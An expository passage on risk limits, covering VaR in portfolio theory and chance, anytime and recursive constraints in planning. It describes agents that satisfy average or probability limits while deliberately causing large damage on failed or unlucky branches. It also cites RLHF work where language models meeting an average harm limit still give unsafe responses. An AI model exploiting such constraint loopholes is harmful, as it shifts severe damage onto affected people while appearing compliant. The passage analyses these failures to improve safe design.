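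*Portfolio choices and VaR constraint with a defaultable asset* (Barucci and Cosso, 2011) describes how this kind of limit works. At each moment, the investor calculates her VaR over a short window, such as ten days, assuming her portfolio weights stay constant. This VaR must not exceed a fixed fraction of her current wealth.

Under this rule, the investor controls only how much stock she holds. Holding less reduces common and rare losses together, so the VaR limit acts as a cap on her stock holdings. She can no longer arrange to be safe in most states and badly exposed in a few, because that requires heavy trading near the boundary. This is also why Cuoco and colleagues can convert any limit on the average loss in the tail into an equivalent VaR limit. The rule effectively removes one premise of the argument for gambling, which is that the agent can influence how it fails.

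Basak and Shapiro say they also analysed a VaR limit applied repeatedly over time and found that the best plan keeps the same structure, but their article omits the details. The two findings probably differ because an investor facing a series of separate tests can still trade freely between them.

Checking the limit continuously doesn't always reduce risk. Cuoco and colleagues assume constant stock volatility. Barucci and Cosso let volatility rise as the price falls and allow the price to reach zero. They find that, for an investor slightly more risk-averse than one with logarithmic utility, the limit increases stock holdings for a wide range of parameters, even before it binds, because she anticipates that it might bind later. The effect is small, and it reverses when default is very likely or when the investor is slightly less risk-averse than one with logarithmic utility. They also report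 that Leippold and colleagues could not establish a single direction for the effect in a model with more general changes in volatility.

Traders with limited liability are a harder test. According to Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, a one-off VaR limit does nothing to restrain a trader who barely minds extreme losses, because he can build a position that makes a small gain most of the time and suffers an enormous loss very rarely. A continuous limit does restrain him, provided that the stock isn't too attractive. With an interest rate of zero, the condition is

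$$\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}<\frac{-\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}{\sqrt{\Delta}},$$

where $\mu$ is the stock's expected annual return, $\sigma$ is its volatility, $\Delta$ is the length of the window in years, and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $\alpha$. For a 1% VaR over ten of a year's 250 trading days, the right-hand side is 11.6. The stock in Armstrong and colleagues' own illustrations has a ratio of 0.6, so the condition is easy to meet.

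The size of the permitted loss does not appear in the condition, but it determines how much stock the trader may hold, and a loose limit can still hurt the trader's risk-averse manager. In one illustration with a continuous limit on expected shortfall, the manager would be better off without any trading once the permitted loss exceeds about 130% of the initial capital.

Derivatives weaken the protection again. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a trader who can hold options directly could keep replacing one set of risky options with another while satisfying even an expected-shortfall limit at every moment. An option's payoff can have a sudden drop built in, so he can again control which losses are rare and how large they are, without trading heavily in the stock to create the drop.

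### Markets and real institutions

If many investors follow VaR limits, their trading also affects prices. In Basak and Shapiro's model of the whole market, it makes share prices less volatile when the market is up and more volatile when it is down, because these investors all want more stock near the boundary of the worst states, which they leave uninsured.

*The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, 2002) revises this model to remove an artificial jump in prices, which occurs in the original when every investor drops the limit at the same moment. Its conclusion is more favourable. With half of investors under a VaR limit, the market is usually calmer and severe losses are less likely.

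The exceptions depend on how the limit is set. With a failure allowance of 5%, falls of more than 25% become more likely than in a market without limits. With an allowance of 1% and a floor at 99% of initial wealth, falls of more than 30% become more likely. Large falls also become more likely if investors spend a large share of their wealth along the way, because they then find it harder to recover from losses and take more risk. Berkelaar and colleagues call this a gambling strategy and point out that people who hate small losses but take risks once they have fallen behind act in a similar way.

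These results are all about models. Basak and Shapiro prove that a plan with their three regions is optimal if such a plan exists, but they establish existence only by solving particular cases numerically. They assume a complete market, no trading costs and an investor who knows the probabilities. A real bank would find it hard to identify the most expensive 1% of states in advance, which should weaken the effect.

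This literature has only indirect evidence about real institutions. Basak and Shapiro suggest that their model might explain the large losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, if those firms were relying on VaR as press reports indicated. They do not test this against the firms' trades. Barucci and Cosso suggest that VaR limits help explain why, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held securities that paid well except in a catastrophe. They also cite empirical work linking VaR limits to borrowing that rises and falls with asset values. That pattern could make markets less stable, but it doesn't show that banks deliberately left the worst states uninsured.

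Regulators have taken the theoretical objections seriously without waiting for such evidence. According to *On the asymptotic shape of quantile surfaces* (2026), the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has replaced VaR with expected shortfall for market risk, and the European Union is due to enforce the change in January 2027. European insurers remain under Solvency II, a VaR rule that sets their required capital at a 99.5% confidence level over one year.

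## What does an agent do once it has already failed?

Basak and Shapiro's investor decides in advance which states to abandon. An agent in a Markov decision process acts step by step, so it can find out partway through a run that it has already failed. From then on, the run counts as a failure whatever the agent does, so its best policy is the one it would follow with no threshold, however much damage that does.

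### Two definitions of failure

In a chance-constrained MDP, the agent maximises reward (or minimises cost) while keeping the probability of a failed run at or below $\delta$. In one version, a run fails if the agent ever enters a bad state, such as the foot of a cliff:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_k \text{ is bad for some step } k)\le\delta .$$

In the other version, each action has a cost $c_t$, and a run fails if their total exceeds a budget $B$. This is the earlier chance constraint on total harm, with $B$ as the limit.

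Both are joint constraints, which apply to the run as a whole. A stage-wise constraint instead limits the probability of being in a bad state at each step separately. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) argue in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that the joint form makes more sense for tasks with a fixed end. But it is harder to work with, and according to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most earlier work relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

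A joint constraint counts each failed run once, however long the failure lasts and however far the run exceeds its budget.

### Tracking the remaining allowance

To keep within $\delta$, a planner needs to know how much risk lies ahead. The usual measure is the execution risk, the probability that the run fails from a given state onwards. Khonji computes it backwards from the end of the run:

$$\mathrm{ER}_\pi(s)=r(s)+\big(1-r(s)\big)\sum_{s'}P(s,\pi(s),s')\,\mathrm{ER}_\pi(s').$$

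Here $r(s)$ is the probability of failing in state $s$ itself. The factor $1-r(s)$ means later failures count only if the run has not already failed. *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) searches forward through possible plans and uses optimistic estimates of this risk to discard branches that are bound to exceed the limit.

The remaining allowance changes as the run unfolds. Suppose a van starts with an allowance of 5% and has an even chance of finding the road clear or icy. Its plan carries a 1% risk of failure on the clear road and a 9% risk on the icy one, which averages 5%. If the road turns out to be icy, the van subtracts the risk it had set aside for the clear road and divides by the probability of ice:

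$$\frac{0.05-0.5\times 0.01}{0.5}=0.09 .$$

The agent's allowance has risen from 5% to 9%, although nothing has gone wrong with the plan. Brázdil and colleagues update the allowance in this way after every action.

Suppose instead that the van fails if it meets a traffic jam, which happens 5% of the time, and runs no other risk. After a jam, the same calculation gives $0.05/0.05=1$, so the van has an allowance of 100% for the rest of the run. Brázdil and colleagues' algorithm skips the step that enforces the limit when the allowance is 1, because the probability of failure cannot exceed 1.

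Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2015), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, track risk differently. Their method uses the fact that the probability of ever failing is at most the sum of the probabilities of being in a bad state at each step:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{fail at some step})\le\sum_k \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_k\text{ is bad}).$$

Limiting the sum of the failure probabilities at each step also limits the joint probability of failure. The engineering magazine Tech Briefs describes this idea as risk allocation, in which the planner divides the joint limit among the steps. The method is cautious because it counts a failure once for each step it lasts. A plan with a 2% chance of straying into a restricted area for three steps adds 6% to the sum, so a 5% limit rejects it.

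### After the run has failed

Schmid and colleagues solve the joint problem without this approximation. They add a flag to the state that starts at 1 and switches permanently to 0 if the run leaves the safe set. As with the bonus described earlier, the agent collects $\lambda$ at the end if the flag is still 1. Once the flag is 0, the agent can no longer earn the bonus, so it minimises its expected cost until the run ends. That part of the policy does not depend on $\lambda$, so they compute it once and reuse it for every level of strictness.

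The threshold can still affect the agent's position when it fails. For example, the limit left the investor with less money in the worst states.

In one example, a simulated vehicle tries to stay close to a central point for 20 steps while random disturbances push it around. It has to keep out of a restricted area with probability 0.9. Under Ono and colleagues' method, a vehicle that strays into the area leaves as fast as it can, because it incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ for every step it spends there. Under the exact solution, it carries on through the area, because only the first step inside is penalized. Both policies meet the 90% requirement, and the exact one has a lower average cost, 7,260 against 7,580.

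Penalizing every bad step treats time in failure as a crude measure of severity. This is useful if harm grows with time spent in the restricted area, but irrelevant if the vehicle is destroyed on entry. The penalty can also make the agent less safe. Schmid and colleagues describe a choice between a 10% chance of failing early and staying in failure for three steps, and a 20% chance of failing at the last step. The expected penalties are $0.3\lambda$ and $0.2\lambda$, so if the two policies are otherwise equal, the agent picks the one that fails twice as often.

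Their second example is a fishery that wants the largest possible catch over 100 periods while keeping at least 13 units of fish with probability 0.75. Below that level, the stock almost never recovers. The exact policy catches whatever remains when the stock is in serious danger. With a repeated penalty, the fishery protects the stock until near the end, then deliberately crashes it when few periods are left to be penalized. The catches are 130 and 122 units, respectively. The exact policy ignores any extra harm from finishing off a doomed stock, though that harm may be small. Even if the stock could recover, the policy would spare it only if that increased the catch within the 100 periods.

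An agent can also fail on purpose to save resources, as the courier company did. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, simulate a delivery robot that has to reach its target with probability 0.6 while using as little drive effort as possible. In the simplest of four environments, its drive effort averaged 16.4 on successful runs and 0.96 on failed ones, because on most of the failed runs it hardly leaves the starting point. Staying put is the mildest way to fail, but the robot does it only to save energy and would crash instead if that saved more.

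The 2023 paper calls such policies potentially "controversial" and says that the formulation suits tasks that restart many times and whose constraints stop mattering once the agent has broken them. A contract with a fixed deadline and no penalty for further delay fits this description, but damage to people or property usually doesn't, since a second injury is as bad as the first.

### If the run ends at failure

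Many models, including that of Brázdil and colleagues, end the run when a failure occurs, which rules out bad behaviour afterwards. This makes sense for a robot that has been destroyed, but it leaves the severity of a failure out of the model, because a stranded robot and an exploded building both have a future reward of zero.

Ending the run does give the agent a reason to avoid failure, because the agent loses all its future reward. That reason gets weaker as the run goes on, and at the last step there is no future reward to lose. McMahan and Zhu (2024) point out in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that if a run stops as soon as the agent exceeds its budget, the agent still has an incentive to take unsafe actions, because it keeps what it has earned so far.

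The model may also stop at a minor failure while the real robot keeps moving. In that case the planner has not worked out what the robot should do next, so the robot's behaviour is as arbitrary as the "don't care" actions in Steinmetz and colleagues' plans.

### McMahan and Zhu's construction

McMahan and Zhu prove that the best policy under a chance constraint can exceed its budget by any amount. The proof uses a process with a single state and two steps.

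1. The agent has a budget $B$ and has to keep the probability of exceeding it at or below $\delta$.
2. At the first step, whatever the agent does, it incurs a cost of $yB/(2\delta)$ with probability $\delta$ and no cost otherwise. The number $y$ can be as large as we like.
3. At the second step, the agent can take an action that earns a reward $x$ and costs $B$, or do nothing.

If the first step cost nothing, the rewarding action brings the total cost to exactly $B$, which is within the budget. If the first step was costly, the action takes the total over the budget, but this happens with probability $\delta$, which the constraint permits. The agent therefore always takes the rewarding action and earns $x$. Refusing it after a costly first step would lower the average reward to $(1-\delta)x$ with no benefit, because a chance constraint limits how often the total exceeds the budget, not by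 how much.

The proof is correct, but the unlimited overshoot comes mostly from the random cost. With $B=10$, $\delta=0.05$ and $y=10$, the first cost is 1,000 and the final total is 1,010, so an agent that added no cost of its own would have reduced the total by only 1%. The agent's own contribution can never exceed $B$ here, because the same action has to fit within the budget on a good run. Once the random cost is larger than the budget, no policy could guarantee staying within it.

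### When the agent chooses the damage

With a small change, the agent chooses whether to do the damage. Suppose a delivery van has a damage budget of 10 and must keep the probability of exceeding it at or below 5%. On 95% of runs, the road is clear and the van does no damage. On the other 5%, it gets stuck in a jam and its cargo spoils, which counts as 11 damage. It can then stop, or drive through a street market to make one more delivery, which earns a reward of 3 and does another 500 damage.

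| | Stop after a jam | Drive on after a jam |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of damage above 10 | 5% | 5% |
| Extra reward per run, on average | 0 | 0.15 |
| Total damage on a run with a jam | 11 | 511 |
| Damage per run, on average | 0.55 | 25.55 |

Driving on adds $0.05\times 3=0.15$ to the expected reward and still satisfies the chance constraint, so a van that maximises reward under this constraint drives through the market after every jam. It would do so even if the damage were 500 million.

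The constraint did not create this incentive, because an unconstrained van would drive on too. The constraint can also prevent a lot of damage. Suppose the route through the market is also open on clear days, with the same reward and the same damage. The unconstrained van would take it on every run, but the constrained van takes it only after a jam, because jams already use up the whole allowance. Average damage falls from about 500 to about 26, and nearly all the remaining damage comes from choices the van makes after it has failed.

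The van would stop taking the market route if its objective penalized damage even slightly. The route gains 3 and causes 500 units of damage, so any penalty above 0.006 per unit is enough.

### Why a smaller budget does not help

Cutting the van's budget from 10 to 5 to leave a safety margin doesn't stop it from driving on, because the jam still uses 11 and breaks the budget 5% of the time. A budget of zero gives the same result.

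A larger budget doesn't help by itself either. With a budget of 11, a jam alone no longer counts as a failure, but driving on after one does. The van drives on in 5% of runs, which the constraint allows. If the designer also cuts the allowance to 1%, the van can drive on after at most one jam in five. It stops after every jam only when the allowance is zero.

Shrinking the budget can also block harmless actions. In another version of McMahan and Zhu's example, the first step costs exactly $B$ with probability $\delta$ and nothing otherwise. The sensible policy takes the rewarding action only if the first step cost nothing, so it earns $(1-\delta)x$ on average and never exceeds $B$. Under any smaller budget, the runs where the first step costs $B$ use up the allowed probability of going over. The agent therefore has to refuse the rewarding action when the first step cost nothing, because taking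 it would exceed the new budget. When the first step cost $B$, the agent is already over budget, so it takes the action. With $\delta=0.05$, it collects the reward on 5% of runs instead of 95%, and these are exactly the runs on which collecting it takes the total above $B$.

### Requiring certainty

McMahan and Zhu's remedy is an anytime constraint, which the agent has to satisfy at every step of every possible run:

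$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k}c_t\le B\ \text{ for every step } k\Big)=1 .$$

One example is a car with a limited fuel tank, where refuelling counts as a negative cost. The car can't run on fuel it will buy later, so its total cost has to stay within the budget throughout the journey.

The agent needs to keep track of its total cost so far. McMahan and Zhu therefore replace each state $s$ with a pair $(s,c)$, where $c$ is that total. They allow an action only if no cost it could incur would push the total above $B$. Starting from the initial state with a total of zero, they add every pair that the allowed actions can lead to, and repeat this for each step. The result is an ordinary MDP with no constraint, which standard planning or learning methods can solve. A pair with no allowed actions has a value of minus infinity, so the best policy avoids any route that might lead to it.

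In the example where the first step may cost exactly $B$, the agent's total cost after that step is either $B$, in which case it can only do nothing, or zero, in which case it can take the reward. The solution is the sensible policy that the chance constraint did not produce.

This method can take a lot of computation because finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. McMahan and Zhu show this with the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. At each step, the agent can take one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. If the agent has two budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard. The exact method is efficient if the costs need only a few digits, but it took about a minute on randomly generated hard problems with 15 steps.

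They also offer an approximation that rounds costs down and so tracks fewer totals. Its policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that obeys the constraint exactly, and never exceeds the budget by more than a chosen margin. With a 10% margin, it handled 100 steps in two seconds. A designer who can't accept any overspending can run it with a slightly smaller budget. Unlike shrinking the budget of a chance constraint, this guarantees compliance, but it may sacrifice a lot of reward. For example, if the only valuable action costs exactly 10, a budget of 9.99 rules it out.

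The more serious problem is that there may be no policy certain to comply. The van can't avoid the jam, so with a budget of 10 the method reports that the problem is infeasible. Schmid and colleagues' simulated vehicle has the same difficulty, because random disturbances of unlimited size could always push it into the restricted area. Anytime constraints therefore suit resources with known worst-case use, like fuel, better than open-ended hazards.

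The designer could raise the van's budget to 11, and the van would then stop after every jam. But it could also do up to 11 of damage on a clear day. Leaving the spoiled cargo out of the budget would avoid this, because the budget would then cover only damage that the van can prevent.

### What the algorithms guarantee

Algorithms for chance-constrained MDPs guarantee at most that failures are rare enough and that the policy scores well on its second objective. None of them limits the size of a violation.

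Santana and colleagues' algorithm finds the best policy among those that do not randomise. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) warns that if the search stops early, the true risk can be much larger than the algorithm's estimate, because the estimate is optimistic about states the search has not explored. *Vulcan* (2018) notes that the algorithm can also handle risk limits that vary with expected reward, because it computes reward and risk explicitly.

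Khonji's algorithm respects the limit on failure and comes as close as the user wants to the best non-randomising policy. It runs efficiently if each state shares possible futures with only a few others. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact solution for problems with finitely many states and actions. For tasks with both a target and a danger zone, its flag records whether a run is still going, has reached the target or has failed, but not how badly it failed.

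Lu and Yi (September 2026) consider an agent that has to learn how its environment behaves. Their method, the Bellman distributional certificate, is a table that gives an upper estimate of the probability of exceeding the budget for each combination of state, remaining budget and time. The method rounds budgets down and costs up, and assumes the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data, so it errs on the side of caution. One set of samples is enough to check every candidate policy, including those the agent finds only after looking at the data.

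With high probability, the resulting policy satisfies the original chance constraint and earns nearly as much as the best policy that meets a slightly stricter constraint. Lu and Yi also prove that no method can do this with substantially fewer samples. Their result assumes that each action has only a few possible outcomes and that a separate planner can solve the constrained problem, which may take a long time. A second algorithm, which doesn't need to estimate the transition probabilities, tests its final policy on fresh runs and returns "unresolved" if the policy fails the test. This algorithm does not guarantee that the policy is close to the best one.

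The certificate gives every exhausted budget the value −1, however far the agent has exceeded it. Once a budget has that value, the estimated probability of violation is 1 whatever the agent does, so only reward distinguishes its remaining options. The van would still drive through the market. Lu and Yi allow several budgets at once, and a second, larger budget with a smaller allowance could restrain the van, but the same problem would return once the van had exceeded that budget too.

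Lu and Yi test the method on a simulated power grid with a battery, measuring how severely the transmission lines are overloaded in each run. The constraint requires the total overload to stay below a set level on at least 85% of runs. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the method found the best policy that satisfies this constraint in all 60 trials. Although the simulation measures the severity of every overload, the constraint depends only on whether each run's total stays below the set level.

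## Why can a policy obey a limit on average and break it knowingly?

An agent that has already failed may have no reason to limit further damage, but an agent can also take far more risk than its limit seems to allow while success is still possible. On a stormy morning, the courier company that serves the mountain village knows it won't deliver, so its probability of failure that day is 100%. It still meets its 95% threshold, because the threshold applies to its whole plan and the company delivers on every fair or rainy day.

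### Safe branches pay for dangerous ones

Suppose the first thing an agent observes puts it on one of several branches. If branch $i$ has probability $p_i$ and the policy's expected cost on that branch is $c_i$, a limit $d$ set at the start requires only that

$$\sum_i p_i\,c_i\le d .$$

Any single $c_i$ can be well above the limit $d$, as long as the costs in other branches are low enough to keep the average within it. The less likely a branch is, the higher its cost can be. A branch with probability 1% can have an expected cost of 100 times the limit if the other branches have zero cost.

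The same is true of success thresholds, because a limit on the probability of failure is an expected-cost constraint in which failing costs 1. Shi, Karapetyan and colleagues (2022) use this conversion in *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* to plan for a drone that has to visit a series of points and can recharge by meeting a ground vehicle. The drone's energy use is random, and the plan minimises travel time while keeping the probability of running out of charge within a set tolerance. Entering the out-of-charge state, which can happen only once per run, has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0.

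### Haviv's counterexample

Planning algorithms usually rely on Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that an optimal policy is also optimal from every state it can lead to. This lets a planner work backwards from the end and solve each state once, without considering how the agent got there. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) showed that the principle can fail when there is a limit on an average.

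In his example, a process starts in state $x$. With probability 0.5 it moves to region 1 and stays there forever. Otherwise it moves to state $y$, where the agent chooses between regions 2 and 3. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

| Region | How the process gets there | Share of time in bad states | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By chance, from $x$ | 20% | 0 |
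| 2 | Action $a$ in $y$ | 5% | 10 |
| 3 | Action $b$ in $y$ | 10% | 20 |

From $x$, action $a$ gives an average of $0.5\times 20\%+0.5\times 5\%=12.5\%$, which just meets the limit. Action $b$ gives 15%, which is over the limit, so the agent has to choose $a$. But if the agent had started in $y$, action $b$ would have met the limit with 10% and earned twice as much as $a$. The optimal policy from $x$ is therefore not optimal from $y$, even though $x$ leads to $y$.

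Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that a form of the principle survives if the limit changes along the way. Let $p$ be the probability of reaching $y$, and $c'$ the expected cost on the other branches. The limit at $y$ then becomes

$$d_y=\frac{d-(1-p)\,c'}{p}=\frac{0.125-0.5\times 0.20}{0.5}=0.05 ,$$

and only action $a$ satisfies it. They prove that, if a suitable price on cost exists, the original policy is optimal at every state it can reach under that state's adjusted limit. The van with a 5% failure allowance followed the same rule when its allowance rose to 9% on an icy road.

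One objection is that a safety guarantee shouldn't change with past luck. An agent in $y$ will never enter region 1, yet region 1 is the reason it can't choose $b$. Chong and colleagues consider this a legitimate concern and give an example in which luck loosens the limit instead. A person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time, on average. If she doesn't win the lottery, she is broke 20% of the time. If she does win, she can save the money or squander it. With a 1% chance of winning, her limit after a win is $(0.30-0.99\times 0.20)/0.01=10.2$, or 1,020% of her time. She can then squander everything without breaking the original limit, because she was unlikely to win.

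Haviv's remedy is a sample-path constraint, which must hold on every run with probability 1. This stops the lottery winner from squandering her money. But his example then has no solution, because half of all runs end up in region 1, where the share is 20%.

Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect, which here means regions 2 and 3. The agent then chooses $b$ whether it starts in $x$ or $y$. But the average from $x$ rises to 15%, so this doesn't help someone who needs an overall average of 12.5%.

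### Making a new plan along the way

A plan is time consistent if solving the problem again partway through would give the rest of the original plan. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, show that a limit on the probability of a final outcome or on an expected final cost generally destroys this property if each new plan is based only on the current state and the original limit. They restore it by letting decisions depend on the whole probability distribution over states, but this usually takes too much computation.

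Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, find that one extra number per constraint is enough when the random events are independent and have finitely many outcomes. For a success threshold, this number is the remaining failure allowance. It rises on some branches and falls on others, as the van's did, and the changes at each step average zero.

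Their example is a dam operator who sells hydroelectric power over 12 periods. The dam starts with 10 units of water and must have at least 10 at the end with probability 0.9. The operator therefore begins with a 10% allowance for failure. This allowance has to reach 100% by the end of any run where the dam finishes too low, and it can fall to zero on the others.

*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) applies a related idea, "risk-to-go", to Haviv's counterexample. Time consistency doesn't make the dangerous branches safer, though. An agent that tracks its allowance correctly never has reason to change its plan, but the plan can still include a 9% risk on ice.

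### The rover in the cave

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that can't observe their situation directly and must act on probabilities. In one example, a rover can drive through tunnel A, which offers more reward, or tunnel B, which is certainly free of rocks. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks does 10 units of damage to the wheels. The limit on expected damage is 5. Before choosing, the rover takes a sensor reading, which is correct 80% of the time.

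| Reading for tunnel A | Probability | Chance that A is rocky | Expected cost of entering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky | 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| Clear | 0.5 | 20% | 2 |

A rover that always enters A has an expected cost of $0.5\times 8+0.5\times 2=5$, which meets the limit. This policy also earns the most, so it is the best one. After a "rocky" reading, the rover enters A even though it expects damage of 8 and could avoid it by taking tunnel B. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction", meaning that on some runs the agent deliberately exceeds the limit to gain reward when it could have complied. Banning randomised policies doesn't prevent this, since always entering A involves no randomisation.

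If the rover replans after a "rocky" reading and applies the limit of 5 again, it rejects tunnel A. In the original plan, the 3 units left over after a "clear" reading offset the 3 excess units after a "rocky" one. Once the reading is "rocky", the "clear" branch can no longer happen, so nothing offsets the excess. Under Chong and colleagues' rule, the limit after a "rocky" reading would instead be $(5-0.5\times 2)/0.5=8$, and the rover would still enter.

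Replanning can leave the rover worse off than a cautious plan would have. In a simplified version of the problem, the rover can bypass the tunnels at the start, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 5. Approaching the tunnels and entering A whatever the reading also costs 5 on average but earns 12, so the rover starts on that plan. If it then replans and turns away from A after a "rocky" reading, it earns only about 6 on average, less than the 10 it would have earned by bypassing the tunnels.

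### Applying the limit at every step

Ho and colleagues' remedy is a recursive constraint. At every point the policy can reach, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must stay within the original limit. Leaving out discounting, the remaining budget starts at $d_0=d$ and changes with each action:

$$d_{t+1}=d_t-C(b_t,a_t),$$

where $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the expected cost of action $a_t$ given the agent's beliefs $b_t$ when it acts. From each point onwards, the policy's expected cost must not exceed the remaining budget. The budget can only fall, so savings on one branch never pay for another. The rover now avoids tunnel A after a "rocky" reading but may still enter after a "clear" one.

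Ho and colleagues prove that Bellman's principle holds again once the state includes the remaining budget, and that the agent never needs to randomise. Every action a random policy might take has to comply on its own, so the agent can take the best one.

A recursive constraint is looser than McMahan and Zhu's anytime constraint, which must hold on every possible run. A rover that enters A after a "clear" reading still has a 20% chance of hitting rocks and suffering damage of 10, twice the limit. The recursive constraint allows this because the rover's expected damage was only 2 when it decided to enter.

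Ho and colleagues suggest using recursive constraints for probability limits too. The courier company would then need a success probability of at least 95% after seeing the day's weather, so it would have to deliver in storms, and its average cost would rise from 1.1 to 2.4. But if a branch is dangerous whatever the agent does, there may be no policy that complies. Haviv's example again has no solution, because region 1 exceeds the limit. A recursive limit on failure probability also doesn't restrain an agent that has already failed, since it can't incur the cost of 1 again.

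### Testing the two kinds of limit

Ho and colleagues compared planners on the simplified cave problem and several others. In Tiger, an agent can take a penalty of 1 to listen before opening one of two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. In RockSample, a rover looks for valuable rocks on a grid, and the numbers in the table give the grid's width and the number of rocks. Tunnels is a larger cave problem with three tunnels, which offer rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and have an 80%, 40% and 0% chance of being rocky, respectively.

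The standard planner, CGCP, looks for the best policy under an ordinary limit on average cost. Ho and colleagues also tested a version that replans at every step and three other existing or adapted methods. Their own algorithm, ARCS, builds a tree of possible actions and observations and discards branches from which no policy can satisfy the recursive constraint. They simulated each policy 1,000 times, except the slower replanning version, which they ran 100 times. A run counts as a violation if the remaining budget ever falls below zero.

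| Problem | Cost limit | Standard: violations | Standard: reward | Standard: average cost | Recursive: violations | Recursive: reward | Recursive: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 5 | 51% | 12.00 | 5.19 | 0% | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| Tiger | 3 | 75% | −1.69 | 3.00 | 0% | −5.75 | 2.98 |
| RockSample(4,4) | 1 | 51% | 10.43 | 0.51 | 0% | 6.52 | 0.52 |
| RockSample(5,7) | 1 | 41% | 11.98 | 1.00 | 0% | 11.77 | 0.95 |
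| RockSample(7,8) | 1 | 36% | 10.78 | 0.95 | 0% | 6.61 | 0.96 |
| Tunnels | 1 | 50% | 1.61 | 1.01 | 0% | 1.03 | 0.44 |

In Tunnels, the standard planner's rover takes the most rewarding tunnel 51% of the time even when it observes rocks there. ARCS never takes that tunnel and chooses between the other two depending on what it observes.

ARCS enforces the same rule that defines a violation, so its zero violations confirm that it works as intended. The loss of reward is more informative. ARCS earns 2% less than the standard planner on RockSample(5,7), 36% less on Tunnels and 39% less on RockSample(7,8). Some of this loss may be due to the algorithm rather than the constraint. When Ho and colleagues made the limit on RockSample(5,7) too loose to matter and gave each planner 1,000 seconds, ARCS reached a reward of 15.3 and the standard planner 24.0.

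In every problem except Tunnels, average cost is nearly the same under both planners, and the recursive constraint mainly prevents the agent from concentrating expected cost on particular branches.

Replanning was an unreliable substitute. It eliminated violations in the simplified cave, but reward fell to 6.12. Violations fell to 31% in Tunnels and 18% in RockSample(5,7), but rose to 78% in RockSample(4,4). Each new plan still has to meet the limit only on average, so it can include its own dangerous branches.

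### Gambling, or using an agreed allowance?

The limit doesn't create the rover's incentive to enter tunnel A. In the simplified cave, a planner with no effective limit also earns 12 at an average cost of 5, so the limit changes nothing. In Tunnels, such a planner earns 1.92 at an average cost of 1.6, and the limit reduces that cost to about 1.

There is also a general argument. Chong and colleagues show that their optimal policy maximises reward minus a fixed price $\mu$ times cost, and that it does so from every state it can reach. Let $R$ and $C$ be this policy's expected reward and cost from some state, and $R_0$ and $C_0$ those of a policy that maximises reward alone. Then

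$$R-\mu C\ge R_0-\mu C_0\quad\text{and}\quad R_0\ge R,\quad\text{so}\quad \mu(C_0-C)\ge R_0-R\ge 0 .$$

If the price is positive, $C$ can't exceed $C_0$. So from any given state, an agent with the limit never incurs more expected cost than it would without the limit. The limit may reduce expected cost too little in a dangerous branch, but it doesn't make the agent more reckless there.

This argument covers only what the designer counts. If every failure counts as 1, the limit does not make the agent fail more often from a given state, but its failures could be more severe.

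Even when the cost measures all the harm, offsetting a higher cost on one branch with a lower cost on another is reasonable only if harm can be added across branches. Suppose a company sends 100 rovers into copies of the simplified cave and pays for all the repairs. Its expected repair bill is 500 whether the rovers bypass the tunnels or always enter A, but entering A earns 200 more in total. A recursive constraint would cost the company that 200 without reducing its expected repair bill, so the company has good reason to give the rovers this allowance.

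A company with only one rover might see things differently, because damage of 5 may be repairable while damage of 10 ends the mission. In that case, 10 understates the loss, and if the designer raised that figure enough, even an ordinary average limit would rule out always entering A. A recursive constraint is a cruder way to get some of the same protection when the designer can't reliably quantify the worst damage.

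Adding up harm is harder to defend when different people bear it. Reliable deliveries in fair weather don't help a villager who needs medicine during a storm. A similar problem arises in training language models. *Safe RLHF* (2023) starts from the goal of making every response harmless, but limits the average cost instead because guaranteeing the safety of every possible response is difficult. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation", because the negative costs of safe responses offset the positive costs of unsafe ones. In its experiments, models that already met the average limit still often gave unsafe responses, and further training under that limit didn't make them safer. Training with a limit on each pair of prompt and response reduced the number of unsafe responses.

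## What happens when costs are counted only on successful runs?

The rover in the cave offset a high expected cost on one branch with a low cost on another, but every branch still counted towards the average. Some planning methods average costs over successful runs only. An agent can then improve its score by letting a high-cost run fail, because nothing it uses up or breaks on that run is counted.

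### Why the ordinary average breaks down

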